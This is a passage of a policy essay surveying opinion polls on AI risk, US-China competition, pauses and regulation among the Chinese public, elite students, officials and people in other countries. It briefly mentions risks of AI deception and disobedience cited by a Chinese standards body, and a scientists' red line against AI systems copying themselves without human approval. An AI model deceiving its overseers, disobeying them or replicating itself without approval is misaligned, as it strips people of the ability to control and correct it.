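No pollster appears to have asked Chinese people whether an American advance in AI would harm China. The nearest evidence is a CISS survey that asked respondents to rate 17 threats. Strategic competition with the United States came first, with 60% calling the threat to China high or very high. The figure was 44% for a "technological blockade" against China and 30% for uncontrolled general or superintelligent AI.

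People who worry about a blockade mainly fear losing access to American technology, such as chips. Someone with that fear might welcome American progress if China could buy the results. In ARI's American poll, by contrast, most respondents chose a statement that described China's advances themselves as harmful.

The Carter Center and Emory University surveyed 2,506 Chinese adults from an online panel between late October 2025 and 1 January 2026. *Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports that 73% agreed that the United States threatens China's national security, but 68% saw common interests with it in technological innovation. If everyone answered both questions, at least 41% held both views. "Common interests" might mean anything from joint safety rules to trade in technology, so I wouldn't read the 68% as support for an AI agreement.

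Chinese views of the United States also change quickly with the news. The two governments announced a trade truce on 12 May 2025, in the middle of NORC's interviews. The share who wanted mainly friendly cooperation was 18% among people interviewed before the announcement and 28% among those interviewed after it. If about half the interviews took place before the announcement, the margin of error on that difference is about 7 points, so the increase is probably real.

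CISS found a similar effect when it gave groups of respondents different news reports about US-China trade. People who read negative reports rated the United States 35 out of 100, compared with 41 for people who read nothing, 48 for people who read positive reports and 50 for people who read neutral ones. If the Chinese government wanted an AI deal, it could probably win over much of the public by changing media coverage, so popular hostility is a weaker obstacle in Beijing than in Washington.

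### What students at two leading universities think

The most detailed survey of Chinese views on AI risk covers students at Peking University and Tsinghua University, many of whom will go on to influential jobs. Corvino and Li (2024) collected 1,028 valid responses between 18 and 20 April 2024, about half from each university. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, published the results in *Survey*.

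Respondents were recruited through "Treehole", online forums that only current students can use. They gave their account names on the messaging app WeChat to receive 3 to 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80), which kept anyone from answering twice from the same account.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% | 9% |
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7% | 12% |
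| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| Large-scale AI development should pause worldwide for at least six months | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| AI will be developed safely without US-China cooperation | 26% | 61% | 14% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 64% | 19% |

Support for a pause was far below the 58% to 61% that YouGov found in the United States a year earlier. Most of the students probably saw too little danger to justify stopping. In the simplified version of Roussel and colleagues' model, a person who thinks AI poses almost no risk of disaster should oppose even a conditional pause. Another possible reason is that American models were ahead in April 2024. The question described a worldwide pause, so America wouldn't have raced ahead during it, but the freeze would have kept China in second place.

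The 61% who rejected the statement about cooperation seem to favor working with the United States. The wording strengthens this result in one way, because students who tend to agree with any statement would have been counted on the other side. But it also makes the result harder to interpret, because a student who thinks AI will be unsafe whatever the two governments do would also disagree, and so might one who thinks cooperation is necessary but impossible.

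The students were volunteers at two elite universities, so the results don't describe Chinese students in general, let alone the public. WeChat accounts can also identify their owners, which may have made some students careful. Corvino and Li point out that the two most political results, support for government regulation and for cooperation, match the government's own position. But the students ranked surveillance and loss of privacy first among the risks of AI. Because the Chinese government runs a vast camera network, this suggests that at least some of them answered candidly.

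Another Chinese survey, cited by Corvino and Li, found the same preference for rules over a pause. In the survey, by the Beijing research organisation Center for Long-term AI, 91% wanted mandatory ethics and safety rules for large AI models used in social services. Only 27% supported a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6% supported pausing all research on large models. If respondents could choose only one of these answers, about a third favoured some kind of pause, close to the students' 35%.

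### Optimism about AI

Chinese respondents are among the world's most optimistic about AI. Asterisk's *China’s Last Bus* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which over 85% of Chinese respondents thought AI was more beneficial than harmful, compared with under 45% of Americans. People who expect large benefits from AI have more to lose from a slowdown. In Jungherr and colleagues' nine-country survey, seeing AI as beneficial was the strongest predictor of support for its military uses.

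The optimism may be partly a way of coping. Asterisk argues that in a country that remembers the mass layoffs of the 1990s, an outsider can easily mistake fear for optimism. A worker afraid of being left behind may rush to learn AI and tell a pollster that it's a good thing. If so, the gap between the two countries is smaller than the AI Index suggests, though such fear would have to be very widespread to account for all 40 points.

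People can be optimistic about AI and still have some worry about it. In CISS's 2025 survey, uncontrolled general or superintelligent AI ranked 13th of 17 threats by average score, but above nuclear war and terrorism. The survey asked about threats to China, whereas the students judged threats to humanity, so comparing the two results can't show whether worry has grown.

### What Chinese experts and officials say

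No one appears to have published a survey of Chinese officials or AI researchers on the rivalry with the United States, so evidence about Chinese elites comes mainly from their public statements. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* collects many of these statements. Its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development and chose the statements to show that China is willing to negotiate.

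Some Chinese warnings about AI come from the top of the government. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries". In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control" over AI and for a global governance framework based on consensus. In September 2026 TC260, the body that sets China's cybersecurity and AI standards, wrote that AI shows signs of accelerating its own improvement, and listed deception and disobedience among the risks. Two years earlier, most of the students had dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

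China does not offer to slow its AI development in any of the official statements that MIRI quotes. It calls for monitoring, emergency plans and international discussions, often at the United Nations. A country that is behind has a reason to propose common rules whether or not it would follow them, because the rules might restrain the leader. China also risks little by making these calls while Washington rejects global governance of AI. Letting foreign inspectors into a data centre would be better evidence of China's intentions.

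Some Chinese scientists go further than their government. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, and in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) he argues for slowing the pursuit of superintelligence. China Daily is a state newspaper, and his interviewer was a commentator for People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. That suggests the party allows people to argue for slowing down, but it is weak evidence that the party agrees.

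Chinese experts' public statements may not show what they really think. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* says that prominent people generally avoid contradicting party guidelines and sometimes repeat a message because they were told to. The essay makes an exception for subjects on which the leadership hasn't settled its view. The pace of AI development may be one of these, in which case scientists like Zeng are probably speaking for themselves.

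Chinese AI safety institutions are also close to the state. Zeng and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who has warned of "existential risks", help lead China's AI safety institute, founded in February 2025. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) notes that the network behind the institute includes agencies with direct government ties. These ties make it hard for Western researchers to know whether a Chinese co-author's position is independent, but they also give Chinese researchers more influence over policy at home.

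Cerny and Truex found that some American professionals feel they must sound tough on China. Chinese professionals have to stay close to the official position, which currently favours cooperation on AI governance. Comparing public statements could therefore make American experts seem more hostile than they are and Chinese experts more cooperative.

Private contacts between experts have continued through several political crises. China Focus counts twelve rounds of talks between Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019. In March 2024, scientists from both countries met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI, including a ban on systems that copy themselves without human approval. People who attend such meetings are presumably more interested in cooperation than their colleagues are.

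Even these participants can be cautious about cooperation. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS and a co-author of its survey report, has called for the two countries to rebuild trust on AI. But in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) says they may find it difficult to become partners and should at least avoid jointly causing an existential risk. This argument supports a narrow agreement on the worst dangers rather than a general slowdown.

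### Who other countries think is winning

In 2026 the London firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. The countries were eight advanced economies (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore and the United States) and seven emerging ones (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam) (GZERO Media, 2026). *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that respondents in 11 of the 15 saw China as the leader in AI. Majorities in the other four, the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam, put America ahead.

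News reports disagree about how many people think China is ahead in AI. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that "a clear majority" in each of the 11 countries think so. But the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* says that "at least 40%" in Canada, Britain and France put China ahead. The second description is more specific and suggests that China was the most common answer in those three countries, but not necessarily the majority answer. In Germany, only 23% thought the United States was ahead.

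Thinking that China is winning the AI race did not make people trust it. The Next Web reports that people trusted AI models from their own country most, then Japanese ones, with American models just behind. China drew both strong trust and strong distrust. The United States also faces distrust, with 19% of people outside it saying they did not trust an American model. More than three quarters of respondents thought it important to keep their data in their own country.

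Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a survey of 25 countries, found that more people trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. People in third countries may want AI rules but not want either of the two leading countries to write them.

Respondents to the Public First poll also seem to worry more about AI than about the contest over it. GZERO Media reports that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of geopolitical rivalries. AI came last of 13 issues in the American poll, but Public First's focus on AI development and its question about the next five years probably raised its figure.

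Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, and Nigerians the most optimistic. Americans expect less from AI than Chinese people do, although the US government talks more about winning the supposed race between the two countries. American opinion has worsened recently. Dahlkamp reports that 40% of Americans in 2025 expected AI to make society better and 36% expected it to make society worse. A year later, the figures were 31% and 40%.

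### A seven-country experiment

Lundgren and Tallberg ran their conjoint experiment in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain as well as in the United States, where respondents preferred AI policies that promote safety to ones that promote innovation. The proposals also differed in whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules and whether the rules were national or international.

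A computer set these three features at random, so the effects of the other two average out when the researchers look at one. If people choose proposals with international rules more often than proposals with national ones, the scope of the rules must be the reason. Each respondent judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

Across all seven countries, people favoured government rules and international rules by about 3 percentage points each, compared with 12 points for safety. Those 12 points include pairs in which both proposals had the same goal, and the design shows how many there were. Two values for each of three features make 8 possible proposals and 64 ordered pairs. The software left out the 8 pairs of identical proposals, and of the remaining 56, 24 (43%) had the same goal. Since proposals for safety won 56% of the time overall, they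 must have won about 60% of the pairs in which only one proposal promoted safety:

(0.56 − 0.43 × 0.5) / 0.57 ≈ 0.60.

That is slightly below the 62% that would follow if the computer had set every feature independently.

The overall results hide differences between countries:

| Country | Goal | Who writes the rules | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Safety | Government | International |
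| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |

The preference for international rules comes from the five countries that aren't leading in AI. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with research on trade and the environment, where people's preferences reflect their country's competitive position. Common rules would most benefit countries that can't win the race and would require the two that could win to give something up.

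Chinese respondents leaned towards safety, but the preference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.072). It became significant when the researchers left out the survey weights, so there is probably a small preference for safety in China. Chinese respondents also agreed more strongly than Americans that AI requires regulation (an average of 5.59 versus 5.40 on a 7-point scale). As in the student survey, people who wanted the government to regulate AI didn't necessarily want to put safety first.

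Better-off people were less cautious in this experiment. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the gap in favour of safety was 8.5 points narrower among respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs than among those with none of these. The better-off respondents were not policymakers, and the researchers hadn't planned the comparison. But if officials resemble other well-off professionals, they may be less inclined than the public to choose safety.

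The Chinese preference for national rules doesn't fit the idea that respondents simply repeat the official line, since Beijing calls for global AI governance. But the government also insists on national sovereignty, so some people may have chosen national rules out of loyalty. Some may also have taken "international" to mean rules written by Western countries.

The Chinese public strongly preferred national rules for AI in warfare, whereas majorities in both American parties support a treaty banning autonomous weapons. A weapons agreement may therefore be the easiest kind for Americans to accept and one of the harder kinds for the Chinese public.
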